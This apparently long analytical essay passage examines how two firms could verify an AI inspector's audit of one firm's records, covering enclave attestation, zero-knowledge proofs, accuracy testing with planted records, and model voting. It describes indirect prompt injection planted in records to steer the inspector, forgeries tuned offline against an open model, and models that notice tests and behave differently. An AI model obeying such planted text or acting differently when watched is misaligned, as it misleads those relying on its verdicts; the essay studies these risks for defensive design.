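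*AbsenceBench* (2025), a test in which models compare a text with a shortened copy, found that models are worse at spotting omissions when there are fewer of them. An AI inspector could therefore miss a single email that A removed. Models did much better when a marker showed where something was missing, which is another reason to number records.

A related mistake is to treat a partial set of records as complete. In *When Absence Is Evidence*, Min, Edemacu and colleagues (2026) asked models about items missing from a list. The right answer was "no" if the list was complete, and "unknown" if it was only a sample or covered only part of the question. With no special instructions, three fairly small models gave a confident "no" in 37%, 41% and 76% of the cases where they should have said "unknown". Explaining the rule and asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced this to 12–28%. But when a model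 had to infer from the type of source that a list was partial, it was right at most 28% of the time in the main tests.

An inspector could easily make this mistake with A's records. Suppose it searches for dismissals that an AI agent decided, gets 20 results and finds no violation among them. The search may have returned only the 20 closest matches, so the right verdict is "unsure" until the inspector has reason to think it has seen all such dismissals. Larger models may do better than the ones in these tests, but the inspector should have to state what the records cover before it answers "false". Whether it reliably reports the gaps it notices is a separate question about its judgement.

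### Forged records that fit together

Cross-checking works because lies are hard to keep consistent. A person who invents one email has to remember everything else it should agree with. Software makes consistent fabrication much easier. *Generating a Consistent Enterprise with Era by Eon* (Gruenbaum, Zavida et al., 2026) describes a program that invents a whole company so that developers can test business software without real data. It can create a company with 20,000 employees and about 250,000 records, more than A's records for a quarter, in around nine minutes.

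The program first generates all the facts about the company, including its staff, customers, sales and support tickets. It then writes each fact in the formats of up to 66 business products, so a sales call appears in the call recorder and the customer database with the same time and people. Most events happen in office hours, and the program adds errors to 3% of the records because real records have errors.

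Gruenbaum and colleagues, who work for the company that sells the program, also built a detector that looks for signs of invented data, such as times that advance in identical steps. At first it flagged 55% of the program's records, and after they improved the program it flagged none. They were tuning the program against this detector, so one they had never seen might still catch its records. But a forger could tune a program against the inspector in the same way, especially if the inspector is an open model that A can test on its own computers for as long as it likes.

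*OrgForge* (2026), a simulator of company records, uses a similar method. A separate program tracks the facts and the language model only puts them into words, so the model can't contradict itself. Explaining one credit on an invoice can require following a trail through six systems, from the customer's emails to the log of the original fault. If A built its false records this way, following the trail would make the inspector more confident in them.

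There is little evidence yet on whether models can recognise forged business records. In *THEMIS* (2026), a test on faked scientific papers, GPT-5 was only 44% accurate on the part about AI-generated images. But GPT-5 is an old model by now, and images are quite different from emails.

Inventing a company is easier than falsifying a real one, because nobody outside an invented company can contradict it. If A invents an approval for a large loan, the borrower, the bank and the hourly fingerprints all limit what it can write. But a conversation between two managers about whether to dismiss someone has no outside witness. If A writes a false version the same day and lodges its fingerprint within the hour, the inspector will find a signed, timestamped record that agrees with everything else.

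## Can both sides prove that the agreed inspector ran on the agreed records?

Even if A's records are genuine and complete, B receives only 40 words from a machine it may never have seen, and A could have typed those words itself. A worries that B has swapped in a different program that also copies out A's emails. Both firms need evidence that the inspection used the agreed program, model, questions and records. The next section covers whether a correct run also gives a correct verdict.

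### How attestation works

Attestation can supply this evidence, provided that both firms trust the chip's maker. It takes five steps:

1. Each firm builds the agreed program from the same source code and computes its fingerprint.
2. B sends the enclave a random number that it has never used before.
3. As the program loads, the hardware computes the fingerprint of what it is loading. This is called the measurement.
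4. The chip signs the measurement and B's random number with a secret key that never leaves the hardware.
5. B checks the signature, follows the chain of certificates back to the chip's maker, and confirms that the random number and the fingerprint are the ones it expected.

Duddu and He write the signed statement as

σ = Sign(Hash(program), nonce)

where the nonce is B's random number. Without it, A could run the agreed program once, keep the signed statement and send it again next quarter. A can make the same checks before it gives the enclave the key to its records.

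The GPU needs its own attestation, because otherwise the agreed program could pass A's emails to a GPU with altered firmware. In *PAL*M*, which uses an Intel processor and an NVIDIA H100, the verifier compares the two chips' measurements with reference values from Intel and NVIDIA.

B needs to be able to read the program, because a valid signature on the program's fingerprint shows that it ran but not what it does. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) therefore assumes that the program is public, and relies on it to put fingerprints of its inputs and outputs into the signed statement.

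### Tying the records to the verdict

Duddu and He's system first signs a fingerprint of the model's weights (σ_M) and a fingerprint of the private input (σ_in). It then signs a third statement that covers both, along with the instructions to the model and its output:

σ_inf = Sign(Hash(instructions, σ_in, σ_M, output), nonce)

If anyone changes the model, a record or the verdict, the fingerprints no longer match. B can check every part of this without seeing A's records:

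| Part of the statement | How B knows the right fingerprint |
|---|---|
| Program and instructions | Both firms signed them in the plan |
| Model weights | B downloads the same open model and computes the fingerprint itself |
| Records | A sent B a new root every hour during the quarter |
| Question | B wrote it |
| Verdict | B received it |

To check the records, the enclave would rebuild the tree of fingerprints for each of the roughly 2,200 hours in the quarter and compare each tree's root with the one B already holds.

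B also needs to know that the model read the records once they were inside. Duddu and He's system also signs a statement that the model went through every record in the database. An inspector that searches for relevant records instead of reading them all needs a log of its steps. *KNOX* (2026), a design for supervising AI agents, produces a signed statement for each model call and each decision during a run. Rowstron's protocol also numbers the questions and signs each verdict together with its question's number, so nobody can drop an answer unnoticed or attach it to a different question.

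### What attestation costs

Signing adds very little time. In Duddu and He's document task, hardware attestation added 0.07–0.13% to the time for a query. The system also had to fingerprint the model before the first query, which took 58 to 65 seconds for models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. At the same rate, fingerprinting a trillion-parameter model stored at one byte per parameter would take about an hour, which is short enough for a quarterly inspection.

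Two techniques reduce the signing overhead further. The enclave can create its own signing key, which the hardware attests once, and this cut the overhead to 0.003–0.005%. The enclave can also put many verdicts into one Merkle tree and have the hardware sign only the root. If a regulator asked questions in the same session as B, one signature could cover all the verdicts without revealing either party's verdicts to the other.

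An earlier prototype, described in *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025), looked much more expensive. It used enclaves to run safety tests on AI models. The model's owner and the auditor each send encrypted files to the enclave, which runs the test and signs a statement linking the result to fingerprints of the model, the test code and the test data. The result goes into a public log. A later user can check that the model answering them is the one that got the published score.

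Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama-3.1-8B in Amazon enclaves, which had no GPU, at 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on a GPU. Their prices per 100,000 tokens were $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on an unprotected CPU and $0.12 on the GPU. The enclave therefore cost 2.2 times as much as the unprotected CPU and about 48 times as much as the GPU. They report the second ratio as 21.7, but that is the ratio between the unprotected CPU and the GPU.

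Most of that overhead came from running without a GPU, so it is a poor guide to the overhead A and B would face now that enclaves can include one. The protocol is still useful to them because they could test the inspector on invented records inside an enclave, publish its score, and require the same model fingerprint in the real inspection.

### When the inspected party owns the machine

If A hosts the machine and extracts its attestation key with attacks like those described earlier, A can sign a statement that a program ran when it did not. A knows the records, the model and the questions, so it already has every fingerprint it needs, and all of B's checks would succeed.

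How much this matters depends on who A is. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks confidential computing (the industry's name for enclaves) is probably good enough for commercial work of low to medium sensitivity, but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. Two lenders' work falls well within that commercial range. Still, A would need to break only one chip, and it could work on that chip in its own building for as long as it liked.

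One remedy is to run the inspection on enclaves from several makers. Schnabl and colleagues note that this lets each party choose which attestation to believe, but breaking one enclave is enough to leak the data. That trade-off suits A and B well if A hosts all the machines, because A would learn only its own records by breaking into one, and would have to break every maker's chip to forge a result. However, the machines might well share a weak point, since they would probably all use NVIDIA GPUs. Small rounding differences could also produce different verdicts on different machines, so the agreement has to specify what happens in that case.

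Harack suggests another arrangement for the most sensitive cases. The inspected party runs its computations on its own hardware and commits to them as it goes. Later, it brings the data to a neutral data centre that both sides guard, where the commitments show whether it has brought the right data and the checks run in private. A would have to move its records, or at least the part B wants to recheck, out of its building.

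### Proving the computation mathematically

A zero-knowledge proof of inference would remove the need to trust a chip. A would run the agreed model on its own computers, then send B the verdict and a proof that the model gives that verdict for the records behind the hourly roots. Nobody outside A would handle the records.

The difficulty has been the amount of computation, because the prover has to do extra cryptographic work for every small step of the model's calculation. *DiFR* (2025) cites a system that needed about 2,646 seconds per token for Llama-2-7B. At that speed, proving one token for each of A's 200,000 records would take about 17 years.

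By November 2026, the published systems that *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) compares took 0.02 to 0.9 seconds per token to run a model with a proof, and the recipient could check the proof in milliseconds to seconds. Two of the systems also reported the model's speed without a proof, and they ran 10 to 1,000 times slower with one.

*Sable* (2026) reports proving time per parameter and per token, so its results are easier to apply to A and B. On Qwen2.5-32B, a model with 32 billion parameters, proving took 0.48 to 0.75 picoseconds (trillionths of a second) per parameter per token, or roughly 15 to 24 milliseconds per token. If that rate held for records of 1,000 tokens each, one GPU could prove a full reading of A's records in about five to eight weeks. Zero-knowledge proofs could therefore now be fast enough for a quarterly inspection, especially with several GPUs.

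zkLLM, a well-known system from 2024, took 30.2 picoseconds, so *Sable* is 40 to 64 times faster, though part of the gain comes from a newer GPU. The comparison also shows why some older estimates were too gloomy. *DiFR* repeats a calculation that zkLLM would need 18 days to prove a 2,000-token answer, at 803 seconds for each token. But zkLLM's rate of 30.2 picoseconds implies that the 803 seconds covered about 2,000 tokens at once. A proof system can check a finished text in one pass, which is mostly what an inspector that reads records and writes very little would need.

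*Sable* is not yet zero-knowledge, so its proofs might reveal something about the records. FlashProve, another 2026 system, is zero-knowledge and proves a much larger model at a similar rate per active parameter. zkLLM hides the model's weights because it was designed for companies with secret models. A and B need the reverse, with public weights and hidden records.

A would also have more control over the process than it has with an enclave. It would see B's questions, and each verdict before B did, so a missing proof, like a missing signature, should count as a failed inspection. The model must also give the same answer every time it runs on the same question and records. Otherwise, A could run it fifty times and send the proof for the most favourable answer. *Sable* fixes every rounding step in the calculation, but A and B would also have to fix in advance any random numbers the model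 uses to choose its words.

### Checking only some of the work

An approach that needs less computation is to make the inspected party commit to the whole calculation and then check random parts of it. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the commitment covers every internal value the model computes. The checker picks one value in the output and recalculates it from the values that feed into it, using the true weights. It then picks one of those earlier values at random and repeats the check until it reaches the input. If somebody has used a very different model, a random path should reveal an inconsistency.

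Creating such a proof takes milliseconds, while a full proof takes minutes. Anchuri and colleagues also tried to forge calculations, for example by swapping the final scores to get a different answer, and the checks caught these attempts. A would do something fairly similar if it wanted to turn "true" into "false". But they tested only the attacks they thought of, so this evidence is weaker than a mathematical proof. The method also reveals some internal values to the checker, which might leak A's records.

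*Seal, Then Sample* (2026) instead produces cryptographic proofs for only some of a model's layers. The method scales to a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, although that result comes from a single run.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) checks a sample of whole runs. It considers a company that sells access to a good model but secretly serves a cheaper one. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer, gets an answer, then reveals itself and demands proof. The company must have committed to the model's internal scores when it answered, and now has to show how far they are from the promised model's scores. It cannot show that they are identical, because the same model gives slightly different scores on different chips.

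With about 3,000 audits a day, a company that cheats on a tenth of its requests has at least a 30% chance of being caught each day, so it would almost certainly be caught within a month. Proving one answer takes 400 to 900 times as long as producing it, but so few answers are audited that the company's service slows by less than 1%.

A wouldn't have to cheat often, because one false verdict out of 40 could hide a full quarter's violations. If B demanded proof for four verdicts chosen at random, it would have a 10% chance of picking the false one. It would need to check 38 to reach 95%, so it might as well demand proof for all 40. Random audits work against a cheat who saves a little money each time, but A would be cheating to hide violations.

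*IMMACULATE* also claims to allow auditing without trusted hardware, but its prototype generated the proofs inside an Intel enclave. Guo and colleagues mention zero-knowledge proofs as the alternative, which would require much more computation.

| Method | What B relies on | Cost | Main weakness for A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestation, as in Duddu and He | The chip makers, and nobody having stolen a key | About 0.1% extra | A may own the machine |
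| Full cryptographic proof, as in *Sable* | Mathematics | Often 10 to 1,000 times the computation | *Sable's* proofs may reveal information about the records |
| Random paths, as in Anchuri and colleagues | Statistical tests of how models behave | Milliseconds per proof | Opens internal values, and might miss new kinds of forgery |
| Random audits, as in Guo and colleagues | The cheat being frequent | Under 1% overall | One false verdict is enough |

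### Weights have a fingerprint but no readable meaning

All these methods show that a particular model ran. Harack argues that the parties can inspect code "down to the byte" and prove that it is correct for its purpose, which nobody can do with a human inspector. He describes a demonstration in which OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected each other's code before running it on private data.

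That is true of the ordinary code in A and B's inspection, such as the filter that lets through only four verdicts, but not of the model, which consists of billions of numbers. B can confirm that each number is the agreed one, but no engineer can read them and see whether the model would treat A unfairly in some rare situation. In this respect, the model is more like a human inspector than a program. The fingerprint is still valuable because it shows that the model doing the inspection is the same one the firms used in any earlier tests.

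Full attestation therefore normally requires open weights. If a company keeps the model's weights secret, A and B can only compare this quarter's fingerprint with last quarter's, or with one that an outside evaluator has vouched for. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes letting evaluators study a secret model's internal workings inside an enclave, without seeing its weights. The hardware is ready for production, according to the paper, but nobody has yet built the tools for examining a model inside an enclave.

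For some questions, it hardly matters whether the model is trustworthy. In *Super-intelligence Survival Guide*, Avni, Dolev and colleagues (2026) have an AI system return each answer with a proof that a simple program can check. Their examples include tax calculations, where the rules are exact. The claim "Every dismissal letter has an earlier approval" is also exact enough to check this way, so any model could produce the answer and the checker would catch a mistake. Avni and colleagues exclude free-form prose, so this method couldn't settle whether a manager's email shows a real decision.

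### The model cannot sense the enclave

A language model does the same calculation on an ordinary server as in an enclave, so its only information about its surroundings is in its input text. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (Bottazzi and Park, 2026) tested how ten models react to text about their surroundings. Each model played an inventor's agent negotiating with a buyer, a setting taken from the NDAI proposal for selling secrets inside an enclave. Each tried to sell ten inventions under four conditions, five times each, for a total of 2,000 runs. One of the ten, Claude Opus 4.6, also scored how much of the invention each reply gave away, from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything).

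| What the model was told | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| It is not in an enclave | 0.30 |
| It is in an enclave | 0.45 |
| It is in an enclave, and the attestation check passed | 0.47 |
| It is in an enclave, but the attestation check failed | 0.09 |

An unsupported claim made the models more open on average. A failed check made all ten models more guarded. A passed check had no consistent effect, with seven models disclosing more and three disclosing less. GPT-4o's score fell by 0.53, while Claude Sonnet 4.6's rose from 0.24 to 0.64.

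The experiment simulated the enclave and the checks, which matters little because a model can't distinguish them from real ones. Newer models may weigh the evidence more sensibly, but they still depend on the input somebody gives them. A could put a fake attestation result in the inspector's input as easily as a fake email.

So A and B should leave this decision to ordinary code outside the model, so that the inspector doesn't need to determine where it is running. A's computers should release the key to the records only after checking the attestation themselves, and B's should reject any verdict without a valid attestation.

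### Information barriers for nuclear warheads

Arms control experts have worked on a similar problem for decades. A country that wants credit for dismantling a warhead has to prove to foreign inspectors that the object is a real warhead, without revealing how it works. One solution is an information barrier, a device that takes detailed measurements of the object but shows the inspectors only whether it passed.

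The host country has to trust that the information barrier doesn't store or transmit the measurements, and the inspectors have to trust that the host hasn't rigged it to approve fakes. Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) write in *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* that the barrier moves the problem from the warhead to the barrier itself. Its chips may contain millions of components about 50 nanometres in size, too small for X-rays to check. AI chips have tens of billions of transistors, so A and B are even less able to inspect theirs and have to trust the maker's certificate.

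Other researchers have suggested using computers from the 1980s, whose parts are larger. Kowitt and colleagues avoid digital chips altogether, building a barrier from about 500 ordinary electrical parts, each large enough to X-ray or take apart. It counts neutrons only in time windows the two sides agree on beforehand, and shows the count on a row of lights. Only 15 parts carry the raw, sensitive signal. In tests, the device distinguished highly enriched uranium from depleted uranium, which stood in for a fake. Kowitt and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could still swap a part during manufacture or shipping, and that they haven't addressed how to check the detector or its power supply.

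A language model can't run on 500 parts, but A could build the last gate of the inspection from that few, with four lamps for the four verdicts and no other connection out of the enclave. This would limit what a rigged enclave could send to B, even if A couldn't inspect the chip inside.

In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to avoid recording the secret. *ZKPs* (2020), a review of zero-knowledge methods, describes the idea with photographic film. The host prepares two films that already carry a negative image of a real warhead and seals them in boxes. One box goes behind a reference warhead and the other behind the object under inspection, and a beam of radiation passes through both. If the object matches, its positive image cancels out the negative and leaves a uniform grey, which reveals nothing about the design.

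A dishonest host could prepare one film to match a fake. But if the inspectors choose at random which film goes behind which object, the host has only a 50% chance of avoiding detection. After ten rounds, that chance falls to about 1 in 1,000.

*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports a physical test of the proposal. Because the sensitive information is never measured, nobody has to protect it afterwards. Other groups then worked on methods that respond to particular isotopes, such as the one in *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017). According to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025), these physical tests often need specialised hardware and allow only a limited, one-time measurement.

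The closest equivalent for A and B is a zero-knowledge proof that A produces on its own computers, since B's side never handles a device that has held A's records. The proof can't show that the records are genuine, just as the warhead tests can't show that the reference warhead is genuine. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) suggests taking the reference from a randomly chosen missile during a surprise visit, because a country that relies on its missiles to deter attack will have put real warheads on them. A similarly relies on its payroll and loan systems, so B has reason to believe what they contain. But A's business would run just as well with a false approval log, so B has no such reason to trust A's record of who made each decision.

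## Can anyone check that the inspector's judgement was right?

If every proof in the previous section succeeds, B knows that the agreed model read the agreed records and answered "false" when B asked whether an AI system had decided any dismissal. But the model may have misread the email thread, in which case the signatures certify a wrong answer. Breckenridge and colleagues acknowledge that, for their own signed claims, proof of a faithful run "says nothing about whether the resulting claim is true".

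Proving that the inspector's verdict is right would require a mathematical definition of "an AI made this decision", and none exists. Shumailov and colleagues therefore call a trusted model's guarantees heuristic, and ask only that the model be accurate enough for the parties to accept. So A and B have to measure how often the inspector is right and agree on how many mistakes they will tolerate.

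### What counts as a right answer

Measuring accuracy requires some correct answers to compare with. Breckenridge and colleagues used three sources, depending on the question. Ordinary code can compute some answers, such as the highest price a customer ever paid. Others are already recorded elsewhere, such as a person's income. When neither source was available, the researchers compared the model with three stronger models, which differed from one another by one or two points on a ten-point scale. This last comparison shows only that the model agrees with other models.

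A and B have questions of all three kinds. Code can check whether a letter went out before the approval. The firms may have records of old cases in which somebody confessed or a court ruled on who had made the decision. But whether a manager who skimmed a file for ten seconds really made the decision is a matter of judgement, and people disagree about such cases more than one might expect.

Lawyers have good evidence of how much reviewers disagree, because they often have to search a company's documents and hand over the relevant ones to the other side. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, reanalysed a case study in which junior lawyers and a senior expert judged the same documents from an archive on the opioid industry. The junior lawyers rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered relevant, and the expert rejected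 61% of those that the junior lawyers had accepted. In older studies, two sets of professional reviewers agreed on only 16% to 35% of the documents that either set had marked as relevant. When one expert judged the same documents twice, the overlap was 60% to 81%.

A and B should therefore first test whether they judge cases the same way. People from both firms could separately judge the same 100 invented dismissals and compare their answers. If their answers matched on only 80, no inspector could satisfy both firms on the other 20, and they would need to reword the agreement before attributing such disputes to the model.

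### The test on 21 papers

The closest thing to a trial of the inspector is Rowstron's test on the code of 21 papers. The questioning agent had the paper, and the inspector could see only the code. Rowstron then repeated the test but gave the questioning agent a randomly chosen wrong paper.

| Question | With the right paper | With a wrong paper |
|---|---|---|
| Does the code implement the paper? | 18 yes, 2 partly, 1 no | 21 no |
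| Is there good evidence that the paper's results came from this code? | 19 yes, 2 no | 21 no |
| Does the code seem complete and tested? | 17 yes, 4 no | 6 answers changed |
| Is it of production or prototype quality? | 5 production, 16 prototype | 4 answers changed |
| Is the cryptography correct? | 5 yes, 14 no, 2 not applicable | 8 answers changed |

The inspector did well on the first two questions. It correctly answered "no" all 42 times when the papers were mismatched. With the right papers, five of the 42 answers were unexpectedly negative, but Rowstron looked into these and thought they seemed correct. In one case, the published code lacked the operating system changes that the paper's method depends on.

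The mismatch was an easy test, though, because database code has little in common with a paper about running language models. Hidden delegation would look more like a paper and a program that match everywhere except in one place. The inspector caught two missing safeguards in Rowstron's own code, as described earlier, but that is a single example.

The last three questions are about the code alone, so swapping the paper should not have affected them, and the second run in effect repeated them. Yet 18 of the 63 answers (29%) changed. Rowstron's figure of under 20% is correct only as a share of all 105 answers. Rowstron thinks the changed answers were borderline cases, which seems likely, but those are also the cases A and B would argue about.

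To check the inspector's answers, Rowstron gave the same questions to Gemini CLI, a coding tool with full access to the papers and the code. It agreed with all 42 answers to the first two questions and disagreed with 11 of the other 63, although three of these disagreements were only about the reasons. The worst disagreement was about a system called StreamBox. The inspector had reported that StreamBox's code seemed complete and tested, but Gemini CLI found source files with no working logic in them.

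This check is weaker than it looks because the coding tool ran on the same model as the inspector and could see the inspector's verdicts. Rowstron did not check every answer by hand and tried only one model as the inspector, so the test doesn't give an error rate or show whether another model would do better.

For B, the difference between the two groups of questions matters most. B can expect a stable answer to "Does the approval log name a person for every dismissal?", which is like the first two questions. "Did the manager really make the decision?" is more like the last three, so the answer could change if B asked again the next day. The inspector could ask the model each question of judgement several times and answer "unsure" when the results conflict.

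### Missed violations and false alarms in larger tests

An inspector can miss violations or raise false alarms, and a test that measures only one of these errors can make a bad inspector look good.

The case study that Cormack and Grossman reanalysed also included a commercial AI tool, which sorted 45,004 documents. The expert read a random sample of 1,000 and judged 73 of them relevant. The tool found 64 of those 73 (87.7%), but it also flagged about 160 of the other 927, so only 28.6% of the documents it flagged were relevant. A second expert might have judged some of those 160 relevant. The tool also had a stricter setting that agreed better with the expert, but Cormack and Grossman say it offered no principled way to choose between the two.

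Xue (2026), in *Measurement Boundaries in LLM Financial Agent Evaluation*, found a more extreme case. Two models checked records of what AI agents had done, some of them clean and the others breaking one or two known rules. The model that more often named both broken rules also reported violations in 98 of 100 clean records. It gave exactly the right pair in only 21 of 100 records with two violations. Measured by detection alone, it would have seemed the better inspector, because a model that reports violations in almost every record will flag most of the records that contain them.

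An AI inspector can also err by missing problems. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi (2026), in *Lessons Outlive Their Failures*, had three models audit a personal archive of notes and scripts for outdated statements. The archive contained 47 known ones, and Hassanzadeh Aliabadi planted 20 more. In every run, at least 93% of what the models reported was correct, but they missed many of the outdated statements.

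| Model (average of three runs) | Real errors found | Planted errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 26% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 50% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41% | 83% |

Opus may have trailed Sonnet on the real errors because it handed the reading to smaller Haiku helpers. Together, the nine runs found 30 of the 37 real errors that contradicted another current file, but only two of the five that showed up only in the history of changes. For A and B, this suggests that an inspector would probably notice a log that disagrees with an email, but could easily miss a file that somebody rewrote in April and that is consistent today.

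Smaller and older models did about as badly on a German IT security audit. *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits* (2026) tested how well three of them identified the entities the audit had to cover. The models found between 44% and 57% of those entities, and about half of what the best-balanced model listed was correct.

Some better-looking results are weak evidence about realistic cases. *An LLM-Based Agent for Legal Compliance Assessment* (2026) describes an agent that perfectly separated lawful texts from unlawful ones. But there were only 15 texts, the violations were obvious, and one person had labelled them, so the paper does not treat this as a measure of accuracy. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026) reports an agent that audited a huge collection of Slovak web pages for under $3 a run. A native speaker checked 255 documents, enough to estimate how many of the agent's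 findings were right. Nobody knows how many problems it missed, because finding out would have required reading the pages it passed over.

The same asymmetry applies to A and B. A will complain about every false accusation, but neither the inspector nor B will hear about a violation the inspector missed.

### Twenty violations in 200,000 records

Even a very accurate inspector produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose 20 of A's 200,000 records show hidden delegation. The inspector detects 95% of violations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of clean records, which is far better than the legal tool's 17%. The share of its flags that are right is

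(true flags) / (true flags + false flags) = (0.95 × 20) / (0.95 × 20 + 0.001 × 199,980) = 19 / 219

or about 9%. The other 200 flags are mistakes. To get even half of its flags right, the inspector would have to wrongly flag fewer than one clean record in 10,000. At the legal tool's rate, it would raise about 34,500 false alarms.

The consequences are worse for an honest firm. If A had committed no violations, the inspector would still flag about 200 records. B's question was whether any reserved decision lacked a person's approval, so a rule that answers "yes" after a single flag would find every honest firm in violation every quarter. A would have to appeal each wrongly flagged decision, and by the end B would probably have stopped believing any of the verdicts.

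The simplest improvement is to judge decisions instead of records. Most of the 200,000 records have nothing to do with loans or dismissals. Suppose A made 2,000 reserved decisions in the quarter, and AI systems made 20 of them. The inspector first collects the records for each decision, then judges each decision once. With the same error rates, it would raise 19 true flags and about two false ones, so 90% of its flags would be right. But the inspector now has to assemble the records into files correctly, and it will never judge a decision that is missing from those files.

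Experience from legal work suggests that searches can find rare targets. Cormack and Grossman point to 2009 tests on 569,034 emails, of which 0.3% to 1.5% were relevant to each request. In the results they cite, the searches found 69% to 87% of the relevant emails, and 67% to 88% of the flagged emails were relevant, which implies a false alarm rate well under 1%. But the 20 violations make up 0.01% of A's records, so they are at least 30 times rarer than the targets in those tests.

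### Planted records

Since nobody knows how many real violations the inspector misses, A and B can add some fake ones and count how many it finds. If the inspector misses a share m of violations, its chance of finding all n planted records is

(1 − m)^n

An inspector that misses 5% of violations would have a 0.95^60, or about 4.6%, chance of finding all 60 planted records. So if the inspector finds all 60, A and B can be about 95% confident that it misses no more than about 5% of violations like these. A single miss among the 60 raises that limit to nearly 8%. To lower it to 1%, the inspector would have to find all of 299 planted records.

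A and B would also need to plant innocent decisions that look suspicious, such as an approval that a manager gave by phone and logged late. Otherwise, a model like the one in Xue's test, which found fault with nearly everything, would get full marks.

Neither firm should write the planted records, because A could make them too easy and B might make them impossibly obscure. Someone both firms accept could adapt them from old cases. The enclave would mix them into its own copy of the records, so that no false accusation enters A's real files. Ordinary code would remove them before working out the verdicts. If the inspector missed more than the agreed number of planted records, the code would change every verdict in that session to "error".

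The weak point is the phrase "violations like these", because real violations may be harder to find than planted ones. In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's test, every model found planted errors much more often than real ones. Sonnet missed 20% of the planted errors and 50% of the real ones. An inspector that passes the test with 60 planted records might do far worse on violations that A had tried to hide. Real cases make better tests when they are available. The UK AI Security Institute used an AI monitor to look for cheating in long transcripts of other models' work. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people first collected known examples of cheating to estimate how many the monitor missed. The institute still presents its counts as lower bounds.

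The planted records must also be hard to recognise, because a model that detects a test may be more careful than usual. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, shows more signs of noticing tests than its predecessor, according to the safety report quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026). Hassanzadeh Aliabadi had to hide the planted changes from the software that tracks edits, since the models could otherwise have found them by checking which files had changed. In A's case, planted records would have no matching entry among the hourly fingerprints, so the model should never see the results of the fingerprint check.

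### Asking several models

Another way to reduce errors is to let several models vote. Suppose each of five models is right 90% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

0.9^5 + 5 × 0.9^4 × 0.1 + 10 × 0.9^3 × 0.1^2 ≈ 0.991

The vote is right about 99% of the time. Voting would also nearly eliminate false alarms. If each model wrongly flagged 0.1% of clean records, three of the five would wrongly flag the same clean record only about once in 100 million.

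Models trained on similar text tend to make similar mistakes. If half of each model's errors occur on cases that all five get wrong, the vote is right just under 95% of the time, and adding more models of the same kind won't help. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's results suggest that this problem is serious. One Sonnet run found 50% of the real errors on average, so three runs with unrelated mistakes should together have found about 87%. The actual three found 64%. Across all three models, the nine runs would have missed less than one of the 47 errors if their mistakes were unrelated, but all nine missed the same 12. All three models came from one company, so models from different companies might share fewer blind spots. A and B could measure this by checking whether the models miss the same planted records.

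Majority voting also makes a poor detector worse. If each of five models detects a particular kind of violation only 40% of the time, a majority will detect it only 32% of the time. It would be better to use the models in two steps. In the first, a record goes forward if any one of the models flags it, which reduces misses but creates more false alarms. In the second, all five models review each flagged record with the full file, and the majority decides, which removes the extra false alarms.

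A non-generative method, such as a conventional text classifier, could give a different kind of second opinion. Cormack and Grossman trained one on 2,000 documents that the junior lawyers had labelled, and it did about as well as the AI tool. Training and running it took eight seconds on an ordinary computer, once the documents were in a suitable format. But somebody would first have to label 2,000 of A's records, which would mean letting a person read them or relying on labels from A's own staff.

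### Records written to steer the inspector

The inspector sees only what A's staff and systems have written, which gives A several ways to influence it. In Rowstron's prototype, A's computers also run the search tool. When the inspector searches for "dismissal letter", A's software decides which files match and in what order they appear, so a file that looks bad for A could end up at the bottom of a long list. A would lose this control if the search index were built inside the enclave, or if the inspector read every record, as in the design that Duddu and He tested.

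A more direct attack is indirect prompt injection, placing text in a document to steer an AI model that reads it. A human auditor who found a note saying "ignore this entry" would become suspicious, but a model may treat the note as an instruction. The inspector can't refuse to read text that A wrote, because reading it is the inspector's job. Rowstron concludes that keeping such text out is infeasible without making the audit worse.

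With an open model, both firms can compare fingerprints and run their own tests, which is why the earlier sections favoured one. But A can also run the same model on its own computers and secretly try different wordings until one works. Shumailov and colleagues warn that open models help attackers prepare offline, and suggest that they may therefore not be the best choice. With a closed model, A would have to practise through the provider's service, where its attempts might attract attention, but both firms would know much less about the model.

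A and B could get some of the benefits of both. They could agree on a pool of ten open models and have the enclave pick three at random after A has handed over its last fingerprint of the quarter. To mislead the inspector, A would then need text that worked on whichever models were picked. Breckenridge and colleagues also suggest using several models, since a manipulated record would have to mislead all of them.

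It would also help if the model read each record separately and reported only a few facts, such as who approved what and when. Ordinary code would then combine the facts. Text planted in one email to steer the model could still corrupt the facts reported from that email, but it couldn't change how the model read the other 199,999 records. If the model instead carried one running note from record to record, a single bad entry could affect how it read every later record.

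Rowstron relies mainly on deterrence, since A has to countersign a transcript that includes any planted text the inspector read. Rowstron checked this with Tamarin and TLA+, two formal tools that search a model of the protocol for ways to break it. In that model, B can never accept a verdict unless the signed record includes any planted text the inspector read. This proves that the record contains evidence of the attack, but the verdict may still be wrong.

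The deterrent is also weaker than it sounds, because the full transcript is in the private report that only A can read. Unless a court or the agreement forces A to open the report, B can't use the evidence. Rowstron suggests that B use one of its questions to ask whether the files contain any sign of prompt injection. But text that has already fooled the model may well fool it again on that question, so a different model should answer it. A better deterrent would be to have someone both firms accept read a few randomly chosen transcripts each year. A would then risk losing the whole agreement if it planted text to get one clean verdict.

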